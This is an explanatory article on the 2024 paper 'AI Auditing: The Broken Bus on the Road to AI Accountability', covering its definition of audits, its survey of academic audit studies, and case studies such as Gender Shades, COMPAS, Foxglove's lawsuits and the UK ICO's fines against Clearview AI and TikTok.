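# "AI Auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability" (2024)

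## What the paper is and what it counts as an audit

An AI audit is a check on an AI system by someone other than the people who built it. Journalists, academics, campaign groups, regulators and consultants all carry out audits, and laws in New York City and the European Union now require some of them. *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), by Abeba Birhane, Ryan Steed, Victor Ojewale, Briana Vecchione and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, surveys who audits AI systems, how the auditors work and what happens afterwards. Its main finding is that "only a subset" of audits lead to the outcomes the auditors wanted, such as a redesign, a recall or a ban.

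When the paper came out, Birhane worked at the Mozilla Foundation and Trinity College Dublin, Steed at Carnegie Mellon University, Ojewale at Brown University, Vecchione at the research institute Data & Society, and Raji at Mozilla and the University of California, Berkeley. They posted it on the preprint server arXiv in January 2024. It then appeared at IEEE SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, which met in Toronto from 9 to 11 April and published 34 papers, according to Wyllie (2024), in *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024*. The paper was one of only two to receive a Distinguished Paper Award there, Brown CS (2024) reported. Raji also gave a keynote at the conference, where she said that audits are "not just evaluations", a distinction that underlies much of the paper's definition of an audit.

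Earlier reviews had mostly sorted audits by method or by the kind of organisation behind them. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) went further than most, sorting audits by the company tested, the method and the bad behaviour each audit looked for. Bandy screened about 500 records from a database of scholarly articles, added 36 papers from other sources, and ended up with 62 audits. Of these, 21 looked for discrimination and 29 for distortion, such as a search engine favouring certain news outlets. Birhane and colleagues object that all 62 were academic studies.

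In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) did look beyond academia. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations, surveyed 152 and interviewed ten. But they asked about methods, standards and obstacles, and did not set out to trace the consequences of particular audits. Birhane and colleagues examined 341 academic papers, added cases from six kinds of institution outside academia, and looked for what each kind of audit had led to.

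### The definition, clause by clause

Birhane and colleagues define an audit as an "independent assessment of an identified audit target". The auditor compares the target with "articulated expectations", with accountability as a stated or implied objective.

To count as *independent*, an audit only needs auditors who are separate from the team that engineered the system, or at least a process that is separate from the engineering process. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a companion study of audit tools by the same five authors, explains that in-house auditors still count as independent because they work outside the product and engineering teams. An audit can therefore be called independent regardless of who pays the auditor or who decides whether to publish the results.

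An *identified target* is a specific thing that the auditor names. Ideally it is a system in real use, though a widely used open-source model or dataset can stand in for one. This allowance matters because outsiders often cannot access the commercial product. One audit of the exam-monitoring company Proctorio, for example, tested OpenCV, the open-source software the company had built its product on. Most companies also do not disclose their training data, so researchers audit public datasets and try to generalise from them. Birhane and colleagues exclude hypothetical models that researchers train themselves to make a point.

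*Articulated expectations* can range from loose ethical principles to a numerical threshold. They need not concern fairness. An auditor might test whether a product works at all, is safe, or complies with a privacy law.

The *objective of accountability* is the hardest part to apply. Birhane and colleagues want the assessment to play some role in "consequential judgements" about the technology. Kun (2025) explains accountability more fully in *Can AI be Accountable?*. Someone with standing to ask, whom Kun calls a forum, can demand information about what was done, discuss the answer, and impose a sanction. Kun says there is no accountability without a sanction. An audit mainly supplies the information, and the rest depends on whether anyone is in a position to use it. Since the objective may also be implicit, whoever sorts the papers has to judge what the researchers were trying to bring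 about, and two careful readers could disagree. Birhane and colleagues also count some work not presented as an audit, including Safiya Noble's book *Algorithms of Oppression*.

*Gender Shades* (2018) meets every part of the definition of an audit. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The test was independent because they had not engineered the software, and its targets were products on sale. They evaluated the products against the expectation that a classifier should be about as accurate for darker-skinned women as for lighter-skinned men, and found that it was not. They published the results under the companies' names, so customers, reporters and regulators knew which companies to question.

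Birhane and colleagues cite *Fairness Through Awareness*, a 2012 paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, as an example of studying fairness in the abstract. It defines fairness mathematically, requiring a classifier to treat similar people similarly. That expectation is far more exact than any articulated in *Gender Shades*, but the paper is not an audit because it tests no product and no one is accountable for a bad result. A study that found the same gap as Buolamwini and Gebru in a face classifier the researcher had trained at home would also fall outside the definition. It could count if the gap were instead found in an open-source classifier that companies use.

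Bandy instead required a paper to be "an empirical study investigating a public algorithmic system for potential problematic behavior", and he excluded twelve papers because they examined something around the algorithm, such as its interface or input data. Birhane and colleagues count audits of training datasets, which Bandy would probably have excluded. Because the two samples include different kinds of work, the increase from 62 to 341 may not reflect growth in the field.

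### Internal and external auditors

Birhane and colleagues call an auditor *internal* if it has a contractual relationship with the audit target. This includes the target's own staff and any outside firms it hires, such as consultancies, which most people would call external auditors. *External* auditors, such as newspapers, campaign groups and most regulators, have no such contract.

*AI Auditing* takes its distinction between company-hired and external auditors from *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022). The concern in that earlier paper was conflict of interest, since a company that hires its auditor may also control what the public hears. Its example is HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it and then handled the publication of the results, and reporting on the audit was conflicted. External auditors choose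 their own targets and publish what they like, but they struggle to get information and have little protection if the company retaliates.

The older vocabulary of first-, second- and third-party audits does not exactly match this one. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini reserve "third-party" for auditors with no contract. Raji and colleagues describe a convention under which a third party is an ostensibly independent body engaged to do the audit. By that convention, Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, did a third-party audit. Investigations by journalists are not conventionally considered audits.

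| Who does the work | Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini | Convention in Raji and colleagues | Birhane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff, outside the engineering team | First-party | First-party | Internal |
| An outside body that the company engages to audit it | Second-party | Third-party | Internal |
| A journalist or campaign group with no contract | Third-party | Oversight, not usually called an audit | External |

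Raji is an author of all three papers, so their differences reflect unsettled terminology rather than a dispute between camps. Companies can benefit from that ambiguity. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini recount that when pymetrics, another seller of hiring software, promoted a study of its product as a third-party audit, members of the research community objected in an open letter. The company had funded the study, and several of its employees were co-authors. Under the contract test, the study was an internal audit.

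The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 provides for both kinds of auditor, under other names. The relevant provisions apply to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires these companies to undergo an "independent audit" at least once a year, at their own expense. EUR-Lex's *Digital Services Act*, the official summary of the audit rules, says the company selects the auditing organisation and agrees the scope and timetable with it in writing. These "independent auditors" are therefore internal auditors in Birhane and colleagues' terms.

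Several conditions still protect the auditor's independence. The auditor may not have sold the company related non-audit services in the previous twelve months, may not audit it for more than ten years running, and may not take a fee that depends on the result. The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises. If the auditor's opinion is anything short of "positive", the company has a month to set out how it will act on the recommendations, or to justify doing something else. These conditions are much stricter than Birhane and colleagues' definition, which requires only separation from the engineering team.

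Article 40 deals with "vetted researchers", who are external because they get data through a regulator rather than under an auditing contract with the company. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. A researcher applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, which sends the request to the platform. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the ground that it does not have the data or that handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets, and the regulator decides whether to accept them.

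Much of this was theoretical when Birhane and colleagues wrote. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), researchers have been able to apply for non-public data only since 29 October 2025, and the regulator then has 80 working days to act on an application or explain a delay. Article 40 separately gives researchers at non-profit bodies access to data that is already public on the platform, but in October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok and Meta were failing to provide even that. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) likewise describes significant legal, technical and organisational barriers to research under Article 40. Eligibility is also narrow. A newspaper is not normally a research organisation, so many of the external auditors in the 2024 survey could not become vetted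 researchers on their own.

### Stages, timing and impact

Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into four stages, though not every audit includes all of them. In *harms discovery*, auditors decide what to look for and who might be harmed. For a tool that ranks job applicants, for example, they might start from complaints by rejected candidates. In *standards identification*, they choose the standard to judge the tool by. For hiring in the United States, this could be the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's. If half of the men are selected, at least 40% of the women should be. In *performance analysis*, the auditors test the tool. In *audit communication and advocacy*, they take the result to people who might act on it, such as regulators, the public or the company's own lawyers.

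The scheme condenses the seven stages in the companion study, for which Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 practitioners. The longer version has two stages for obtaining information, one for when the company provides access and one for when the auditor has to collect data from outside. The shorter version includes both in performance analysis, which is simpler but obscures the step where external auditors most often get stuck. Kun points out that even the seven-stage version has no explicit step for debate with the company or for changes to the AI system. In both versions, the auditor's role ends with telling people about the findings and pressing them to act.

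An audit can happen before a system is deployed (*ex ante*), during repeated rounds of design and limited release (*in media res*), or after the system is in wide use (*ex post*). Internal auditors can work at any of these points because they have access to the system. External auditors usually have to wait for a product they can access, which may already have done harm by then.

Birhane and colleagues define *impact* as any change to the audited system, the audit or the surrounding institutions that results directly from the audit. Examples include a fine, a new policy or an altered algorithm. They say they were as inclusive as possible, and they also count press coverage of a previously unnoticed harm. That is generous, since a news story does not oblige a company to do anything and would not be a sanction in Kun's sense.

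Their evidence for impact came from the audit reports and related news stories. They did not test whether a change would have happened without the audit, and for most of these cases it is hard to see how they could have. Documentation is also uneven, because journalists tend to record what their investigations led to, whereas academic papers usually appear before anyone can know, and their authors may never publish a follow-up. A comparison between journalistic and academic audits will therefore reflect some real difference in effect and some difference in record-keeping, and the method cannot separate them.

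## The survey of 341 academic papers

Academic papers are the largest body of evidence in *AI Auditing*, and the only one that Birhane and colleagues analysed statistically. They gathered papers from 2018 to 2022 in two ways. First, they manually searched the proceedings of seven conferences where they thought audits were likely to appear. Two, FAccT and AIES, specialise in the ethics and social effects of computing. The other five (EAAMO, AAAI, CSCW, IC2S2 and WWW) range from general AI research to computational social science. The team read titles and abstracts, and the full paper if they were still unsure.

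The team searched larger collections by title. These were the digital library of the ACM, a professional society for computing, and the ACL Anthology, which holds research on language processing. A title had to include "audit", "accountability", "case study", "bias", "fairness" or "assurance". Three of these terms each returned more than 500 ACM papers, so for each the team kept only the 500 the library's search engine ranked most relevant. Removing duplicates left roughly 1,400 ACM entries, of which 103 met the team's definition of an audit study.

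| Source | Search method | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| FAccT | By hand | 55 |
| AIES | By hand | 40 |
| EAAMO, AAAI, IC2S2 and WWW | By hand | 137 |
| Other ACM proceedings | Title keywords, then by hand | 103 |
| ACL Anthology | Title keywords, then by hand | 6 |
| Total | | 341 |

The three hand-reviewed rows add up to 232, but Birhane and colleagues give 237 in their text. The missing five might be papers from CSCW, which has no row, but adding them would bring the total to 346, not 341. The discrepancy is too small to affect any of their conclusions.

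The title search is a bigger problem. *Gender Shades* and *Large image datasets: A pyrrhic win for computer vision?* are two of the best examples of academic audits that had an effect, but neither has any of the six terms in its title. The second led to the withdrawal of a dataset called 80 Million Tiny Images. *Gender Shades* came out in the 2018 proceedings of the conference now called FAccT, which the team read by hand. If it had come out at one of the larger ACM conferences, the search would have missed it. The dataset audit appeared at WACV, a computer-vision conference that the team did not search.

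Birhane and colleagues say their search was not exhaustive and left out general journals such as *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS*, along with work from economics and sociology. One study they cite as an audit, on racial disparities in speech recognition, appeared in *PNAS*. Papers in those journals tend to get more press and political attention than conference papers, so the sample may be missing some of the academic audits most likely to have had an effect.

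### Four kinds of paper

The team sorted the papers into four classes. A *product, model or algorithm audit* tests a particular system or the model or algorithm behind it. One such audit examined how YouTube moderates comments, another looked at the models the US tax authority uses to choose whom to audit, and a third tested the language model GPT-3 for anti-Muslim bias. A *data audit* examines a dataset that developers use for training or testing, such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The auditor might count the pornographic images in the dataset, or remove part of the data and measure what changes.

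*Ecosystem audits* also examine the people and institutions around a system. In one, Anna Brown and colleagues held workshops on child welfare algorithms with families and front-line workers. The fourth class, *meta-commentary*, consists of papers about auditing, including proposals for new methods and critiques of the practice. Some critiques warn of audit washing, in which a company uses a weak audit to look accountable.

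Birhane and colleagues chart the size of each class by year, and the exact totals can be worked out from the keyword tables in their appendix. For example, they report that 69 product audits, or 32.5% of the class, mention bias in the abstract, so the class must contain 212 papers. The same calculation gives 46 data audits, 15 ecosystem audits and 64 meta-commentaries. The four classes add up to 337, the number of papers that had abstracts.

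So almost one in five of the "341 audit studies" is about auditing itself and doesn't hold any company or agency to account. Some of the methods papers do test their method on a real system, but the team counted each paper only under its best-fitting class. Without the meta-commentaries, 273 audits with abstracts remain, which is the fairer number to compare with Bandy's 62. The paper gives no success rate, but 273 would also be the right denominator for one.

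Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that some papers fit two classes and a few fit three. They do not report how often two readers agreed on a paper's class or on whether it was an audit.

### What the abstracts mention

The team supplemented its reading by counting how many abstracts used certain terms. "Accountability" (or "accountable") appears in 56 of the 337 abstracts (17%), and "bias" and its variants appear in 99 (29%).

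| Class | Abstracts | Mention accountability | Mention bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, model or algorithm audit | 212 | 29 (14%) | 69 (33%) |
| Data audit | 46 | 4 (9%) | 18 (39%) |
| Ecosystem audit | 15 | 5 (33%) | 2 (13%) |
| Meta-commentary | 64 | 18 (28%) | 10 (16%) |
| All | 337 | 56 (17%) | 99 (29%) |

Birhane and colleagues infer from this that most academic auditors concentrate on diagnosing faults and less often call on anyone to fix them. They also point out that ecosystem audits mention accountability more often than any other class, but this is based on fifteen abstracts, five of which mention it. If the fifteen are treated as a sample of all such studies, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 15% to 58%, compared with about 10% to 19% for the much larger sample of product audits. The two ranges overlap, and if two of those five abstracts had used another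 word, the ecosystem share would have dropped to 20%. The descriptions of their work suggest that ecosystem auditors may well care more about accountability, but the count is weak evidence for it.

The other high figure is for meta-commentaries, the papers whose main subject is auditing itself. 28% of the abstracts that mention accountability come from these papers.

The search method also probably makes the overall shares higher than they would be in a sample that the team had read entirely by hand, though it is hard to say by how much. Nearly a third of the papers entered the sample because their titles contained one of the six search terms, three of which were "bias", "fairness" and "accountability". A paper with "bias" in its title will usually have it in the abstract too.

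Researchers may also mean different things by "accountability". Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, call for "accountable" algorithms in their abstract, and in the body of the paper they define accountability as reporting how well a system works for different groups and working to close the gaps. A company could do both voluntarily, without the outside sanction that Kun considers essential. Abstracts also record what researchers were aiming at when they wrote them, so whether an abstract mentions accountability doesn't show whether the paper led to any change, such as a recall.

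### The academic audits that had effects

As evidence of effects, Birhane and colleagues give examples rather than counts. In a single sentence, they credit a data audit by Birhane and Vinay Prabhu with the withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures used to train image-recognition systems. According to their references, the creators' notice dates from June 2020 and the audit appeared in conference proceedings in January 2021, so the effect came before formal publication. Their other example of a data audit is a *Financial Times* investigation, after which Microsoft discontinued a dataset of celebrities' faces. That is a good example of impact, but it isn't evidence about academic papers because journalists did the work.

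They are more tentative about a study of instant-loan apps in India, writing that it "may have contributed" to Google's decision to restrict the data that loan apps in its Play Store can access. Some of the study's authors had ties to big technology companies.

*Gender Shades* is by far the best-documented case, because two researchers later measured what had changed. For the original audit, Buolamwini and Gebru needed test photographs balanced by sex and skin type, but in the two existing sets they checked, 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin. So they built their own set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned the definitive skin-type labels, using a six-point scale.

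In April and May 2017 they ran the photographs through the gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Overall, the products were right between 88% and 94% of the time, but their errors were very unevenly spread. No product misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, while the error rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7%. These women made up 21% of the test set but at least 61% of each product's errors.

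To test whether worse photographs from the African parliaments explained the pattern, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African pictures alone, which were of consistent quality and showed people with a wide range of skin types. The pattern held, and Microsoft's product made mistakes only on darker-skinned women.

They sent the paper to the three companies in December 2017, before its public release, with the company names removed. The names became public in February 2018. That August, Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on the three companies' updated products. They added Amazon, which was promoting its face recognition to police forces, and Kairos, a smaller firm.

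| Company | In the first audit? | Error, darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error, darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error, everyone, 2017 | Error, everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

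All three named companies had released new versions within seven months, and these had improved most for darker-skinned women. They were also more accurate overall, so closing the gap had not made them less accurate elsewhere. In 2018, Amazon's product was about as inaccurate for darker-skinned women as IBM's and Face++'s had been before the audit.

### Did the audit cause the improvement?

The difference between Amazon and Kairos and the other three companies can't be read as the effect of being named, because Amazon and Kairos are not a true control group. Nobody had tested them in 2017, so they might have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point, or not at all. Raji and Buolamwini also didn't pick them at random. They chose Kairos partly because it had already responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, so the audit had already had some influence on it. If anything, that would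 make the effect of the audit look smaller than it was.

In MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, published in February 2018, Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, said that the company had been working on its new model for eight or nine months. He said it "isn't specifically a response to her paper", although IBM had set out to address the questions Buolamwini raised. IBM told the researchers much the same in a written statement, which Quartz quoted. If that is right, the work began around the time of the original test, about half a year before IBM received the results. IBM had an interest in saying that it was already fixing the problem, but a new model trained on half a million images does take time to build.

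On the other hand, both IBM and Microsoft referred to the study when they announced their updates. The group that improved most was also the one the audit had singled out, though that group had the most room to improve. I would not give the audit full credit. Most likely, publicity influenced what the companies worked on and how soon they released it, but the re-test cannot measure by how much.

The size of the improvement is uncertain too. In its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but it counted only the cases in which its classifier was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini found a rate of 17.0%. The companies did not have the original photographs, but *Gender Shades* described the test set in enough detail for them to build a copy and tune their products to it. Repeating the exact test today would be difficult. According to the Algorithmic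 Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, the project no longer distributes the photographs, because EU data protection law now covers many of them, and has released the original 2018 results instead.

Some possible effects came much later. In June 2020, during the protests over racial injustice in the United States, IBM left the face-recognition market and Amazon paused sales to the police for at least a year. *Gender Shades* had helped make face recognition controversial, and campaigners cited it in letters to companies and agencies. But two years of campaigning, further tests and the protests had also added to the pressure, and there is no good way to determine how much each contributed.

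### How strong is "only a subset"?

Birhane and colleagues word their main finding in several ways that differ in meaning. In the abstract, they write that "only a subset" of audit studies lead to the accountability outcomes they seek, which would be true even if 95% of audits succeeded. In the introduction, they call such impact "fairly uncommon", which implies a low rate, but they give no rate for academic audits or any other kind. In their summary table, they describe the impact of academic audits as "often unclear". This last claim is about what is known of the impact, and it is the best supported of the three.

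This is because the team did not record an outcome for each study. They could have labeled each of the 273 audits "led to change", "no change" or "unknown" and reported the totals. Instead, they described the general pattern and picked out notable cases.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that impact is hard to detect and measure, and that the effects of an academic audit may emerge only gradually. They warn against concluding that academic audits have no impact. Yet in their discussion they write that academic studies often had less impact than audits by journalists, campaigners, government and industry. Unclear outcomes for academic audits are not enough to support that comparison.

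Their explanation for the shortfall is still plausible. Many of the prominent papers they read were collaborations between universities and large technology companies, usually about the companies' own systems, and few demanded a specific change. Academics get credit for publishing, and the companies they study are free to ignore them. In the team's reading, the academic audits that led to the most visible changes were those that publicly named a target and caught the attention of reporters, activists or regulators, as *Gender Shades* did.

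Calculating a proper success rate would take a lot of work. Raji and Buolamwini had to rerun an entire audit to find out what had changed after one paper, and they still could not establish the cause. In a simpler follow-up, researchers could at least check whether each audited product still exists, whether its maker responded, and whether a regulator or court cited the study. They could start from the full list of papers that Birhane and colleagues have published.

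## The case studies from outside academia

To study audits outside academia, Birhane and colleagues read about a few organisations instead of counting papers. They covered six kinds of institution: journalism, civil society, government, law firms, consultancies, and companies that publish audits of their own products. They chose sixteen organisations from the first five kinds, and for the sixth they read reports on Google and Facebook. In each case they noted why the organisation audits, whom it works for, which methods it uses and what has changed as a result.

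The researchers read much more material from some sources than from others. They went through 48 entries in the audit section of the website of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. They also went through 70 reports by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), most of which had nothing to do with AI. For the consultancies, they read the main pages and research sections of the firms' websites. Their ProPublica search for "audit" returned so many articles about financial audits that they browsed its technology coverage by hand instead.

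This is a sensible way to learn how an organisation works but a poor way to learn how often it succeeds, because organisations publicise their successes and say little about investigations that everyone ignored. Birhane and colleagues cite eight news articles as evidence that journalists' audits have an impact, and six of them come from The Markup, one of the two outlets they studied.

### Journalists

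ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published the best-known journalistic audit in May 2016. It examined COMPAS, a commercial score that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The reporters compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with records of who reoffended within two years. Among those who did not reoffend, the score had wrongly marked 44.9% of Black defendants as higher-risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants.

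Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a given score meant roughly the same risk for defendants of either race. Both claims can be true, because when one group reoffends more often, a score that is equally reliable for both groups will generally produce more false alarms in that group.

Birhane and colleagues credit the COMPAS audit mainly with prompting years of research on that conflict. They call the audit "canonical" and say it set the precedent for auditing algorithms. They don't name any court that stopped using COMPAS because of it, so their evidence suggests that the audit affected research more than it affected courts' use of COMPAS.

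The Facebook case ended in a binding restriction, though it took years. ProPublica reported in October 2016 that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by race. In March 2019 the US government accused the company of housing discrimination, and in June 2022 a settlement with the Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using its "special audience" tool for housing advertisements. The tool found people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. The consultancy Guidehouse was the independent reviewer under the settlement.

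Academics had examined that tool too. In December 2019, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues posted a study of bias in it, which later appeared at AIES, one of the conferences in the academic sample. Birhane and colleagues cite the study as an example of an audit for legal compliance, but they credit the settlement to the journalists. They give no evidence that the Justice Department relied more on either the study or the journalists' work.

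The Markup, a newer outlet specialising in data-driven technology reporting, got a faster response on credit advertising. Its Citizen Browser project collected data that Facebook users had agreed to donate. On 29 April 2021 it reported that advertisers were targeting credit card offers by age, against Facebook's rules. Five days later it reported that Facebook had pledged to remove discriminatory credit and loan advertisements. Some of its other successes were reactions that don't by themselves force a company to change. After one investigation, lawmakers in Nevada introduced a privacy bill, and after another, a civil rights group demanded a racial equity audit at Google.

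The claim about liver transplants looks wrong. Birhane and colleagues write that journalists' work led to the abolition of an algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients, and they cite two articles in The Markup. The first, from March 2023, is about poorer American states losing out under new donation rules. The second, from May 2023, is headlined "An Algorithm Decides Who Gets a Liver Transplant". The present tense suggests the algorithm was still running, and neither headline mentions an abolition.

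### Campaigners and their lawyers

The six civil society groups in the survey use the widest range of methods. The Citizen Lab checks the phones of politicians and activists for spyware. The Refugee Law Lab interviews refugees, makes films and requests records from immigration authorities. The ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, often go to court.

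In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the ACLU represented people with developmental disabilities in Idaho after the state used a formula to cut their assistance. The ACLU won an injunction against the cuts, and in March 2016 a federal court ruled that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy the constitutional right to due process. This is one of the firmest outcomes in the survey because the state had to obey. The page that Birhane and colleagues cite for the case dates from July 2016, which is earlier than the material they describe searching (ACLU reports from 2018 to 2022 and news from after 2017). They seem to have added the case because it was already well known.

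The Proctorio case is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper says the EFF "won" a student's lawsuit against the exam-monitoring company, but the EFF announcement it cites reports a settlement in March 2022. The student, Erik Johnson, had criticised Proctorio on Twitter and linked to excerpts of its code, and the company had used copyright claims to get his posts taken down. The lawsuit was about those takedowns, not how well the software works. The settlement matters to external auditors, who often face this kind of retaliation, but it did not require Proctorio to make its product fairer or more accurate.

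Foxglove, a British non-profit, is in the law firm category but works much like these campaigners. Its two main successes came within a fortnight of each other in August 2020. The first concerned a Home Office tool that sorted visa applications by risk, partly according to nationality. Foxglove and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants sued, and before any court had ruled, the Home Office said it would abandon the tool. The outcome is fairly easy to attribute to the lawsuit because of this timing and because the suit was specifically about the tool.

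The second success had many more contributors. The pandemic had forced schools to cancel exams, so Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, used an algorithm to adjust the A-level grades that teachers had predicted, and many students received lower grades as a result. Foxglove backed a legal challenge, students protested in the streets, and members of the governing party called for a change. When the government reversed course, Foxglove announced "We put a stop to the A Level grading algorithm!" The legal threat probably helped, but the government might well have given way without it.

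### Auditors who work for the target

Birhane and colleagues contrast Foxglove with two for-profit law firms, Luminos.Law and AWO. Luminos advises large technology companies and markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential". Its public work includes a calculator for measuring bias under New York's hiring law and an audit of RoBERTa, an open-source language model. AWO's blog mostly covers projects with civil society groups. In their main text, Birhane and colleagues say that the effects of the firms' commercial work are hard to identify, but in an appendix they credit AWO with litigation and changes to government and corporate policy, without naming a case.

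This secrecy skews the comparison with campaigners. If a law firm persuaded a client to drop a dangerous product before launch, it would have achieved more than most newspaper investigations do, and nobody outside would know. The client could equally have ignored the firm's report. Birhane and colleagues are right to call the impact unclear, but it isn't necessarily low.

One success among the published corporate reports is Google's human rights assessment of its system for recognising celebrities' faces. Business for Social Responsibility carried out the assessment before the system's release, and Google built some of the findings into the design. Campaigners and members of Congress had pressed for Facebook's civil rights audit, which involved interviews with hundreds of civil rights organisations and advocates. Facebook promised a new advertising system as a result, but Birhane and colleagues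 found no information on whether it kept the promise.

"AI Auditing" also covers three consultancies: ORCAA, Eticas and BABL AI. It finds no clear impact for Eticas and no stated impact for BABL AI, whose clients have included Proctorio. It reports that ORCAA indirectly influenced the White House's AI ethics blueprint, and discusses ORCAA's audit of HireVue, which sells hiring software, in more detail.

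HireVue commissioned that audit and limited its scope to ready-made assessments for campus recruits and others early in their careers. After the audit, HireVue announced changes, including an end to the analysis of applicants' faces. However, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had filed a complaint about HireVue with the US Federal Trade Commission in November 2019, before ORCAA issued its report in December 2020. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that the changes came only after the complaint. The campaigners therefore have at least as much claim to credit for the changes as the consultants do.

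Critics said HireVue had misrepresented ORCAA's analysis, and that the audit was too general to support specific demands. The underlying problem is that when a company sets an audit's scope, it can keep even an honest and competent auditor away from the features people are most worried about, then advertise the result as approval of the whole product. ORCAA could answer every question in its contract correctly, and applicants could still know little about the software used to assess them.

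### Regulators and the fate of two fines

The two government bodies in the survey have very different powers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary guidance such as its AI Risk Management Framework. It has also tested face recognition software since 2000, and in 2019 it published a study of how the accuracy of many algorithms varied between demographic groups. NIST can publish a bad result, as Buolamwini and Gebru did in *Gender Shades*, but it cannot punish the company responsible.

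In its ordinary audits, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) reads documents, runs tests and interviews staff, then rates how far the organisation can be trusted to comply with data protection law, from "high" to "very limited" assurance. It can also investigate companies, order them to stop using data, and fine them. Birhane and colleagues cite its fines against Clearview AI and TikTok as evidence of its impact, though both companies appealed.

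The American company Clearview built a search engine for faces from photographs it gathered online. Birhane and colleagues report a fine of £17 million, but they cite a provisional notice from late 2021. In May 2022, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, fined Clearview £7.5 million. In October 2023, the First-tier Tribunal ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction over Clearview's work for foreign police forces, so no fine was in force when the paper came out three months later.

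The ICO appealed and won in 2025. The judges held that a company can be monitoring people's behaviour, and so fall under the law, even if it only collects and sorts data that someone else may later use to profile them (Mondaq, *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO in appeal*). Clearview then took the case to the Court of Appeal, which scheduled a hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. The company argued that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The campaign group Privacy International argued that serving foreign police does not exempt a company (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

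No ruling had appeared by early December 2026. Even if the ICO wins, the First-tier Tribunal must still hear Clearview's challenge to the substance of the fine and the deletion order.

The TikTok fine still stood after more than three years. In April 2023 the ICO fined the company £12.7 million for using the data of more than 1.4 million children under 13 without their parents' consent. TikTok appealed that June, relying on a rule that protects journalism, art, literature and academic work by requiring the ICO to get a court's permission before issuing a fine. *TikTok loses court battle over £12.7m child privacy fine* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reported that TikTok argued its users' videos were a form of artistic expression.

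The First-tier Tribunal rejected this in 2025, and the Upper Tribunal did the same in August 2026. Both rulings concerned only the ICO's power to issue the fine. Howse (2026), in *TikTok ruling on child-privacy fine sets precedent for online platforms*, noted that the rest of the appeal would go back to the lower tribunal. TikTok dropped the appeal in September and agreed to pay, so no tribunal decided whether it had broken the law. A spokesperson told The News International that the company still disagreed with the decision and that the decision did not reflect current safety measures.

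This is still the clearest example in the survey of an outside body examining a company and fining it, though it is less clearly an AI audit. The ICO objected that TikTok had used the children's data to profile them and might have shown them harmful content, but the legal breach was in how the company handled the data, so the ICO did not have to measure how the recommendation algorithm behaved.

### Do journalists' audits have the most impact?

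Birhane and colleagues conclude that, of all the domains they examined, "journalistic audits result in the most impactful outcomes". It makes sense that journalists do well, because they name a specific company and product and publish for readers who include customers, lawmakers and regulators. Good journalists also collect their own evidence. The Markup, for example, trained a model to predict where products would appear in Amazon's search results, and reported that Amazon was placing its own brands above better-rated competitors. Birhane and colleagues say The Markup's audits are often more thorough and reproducible than some academic ones.

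Ojewale, one of the five authors, told Brown CS that the audits by ProPublica and The Markup were particularly good "largely because they have a comprehensive methodology". Methodology may well explain the audits' quality, but it explains their impact less convincingly. Foxglove relies mainly on legal analysis, interviews and other people's research, but it helped end the use of two government algorithms in one month. In the paper itself, Birhane and colleagues attribute impact more to the choice of target and goal than to how an audit is carried out.

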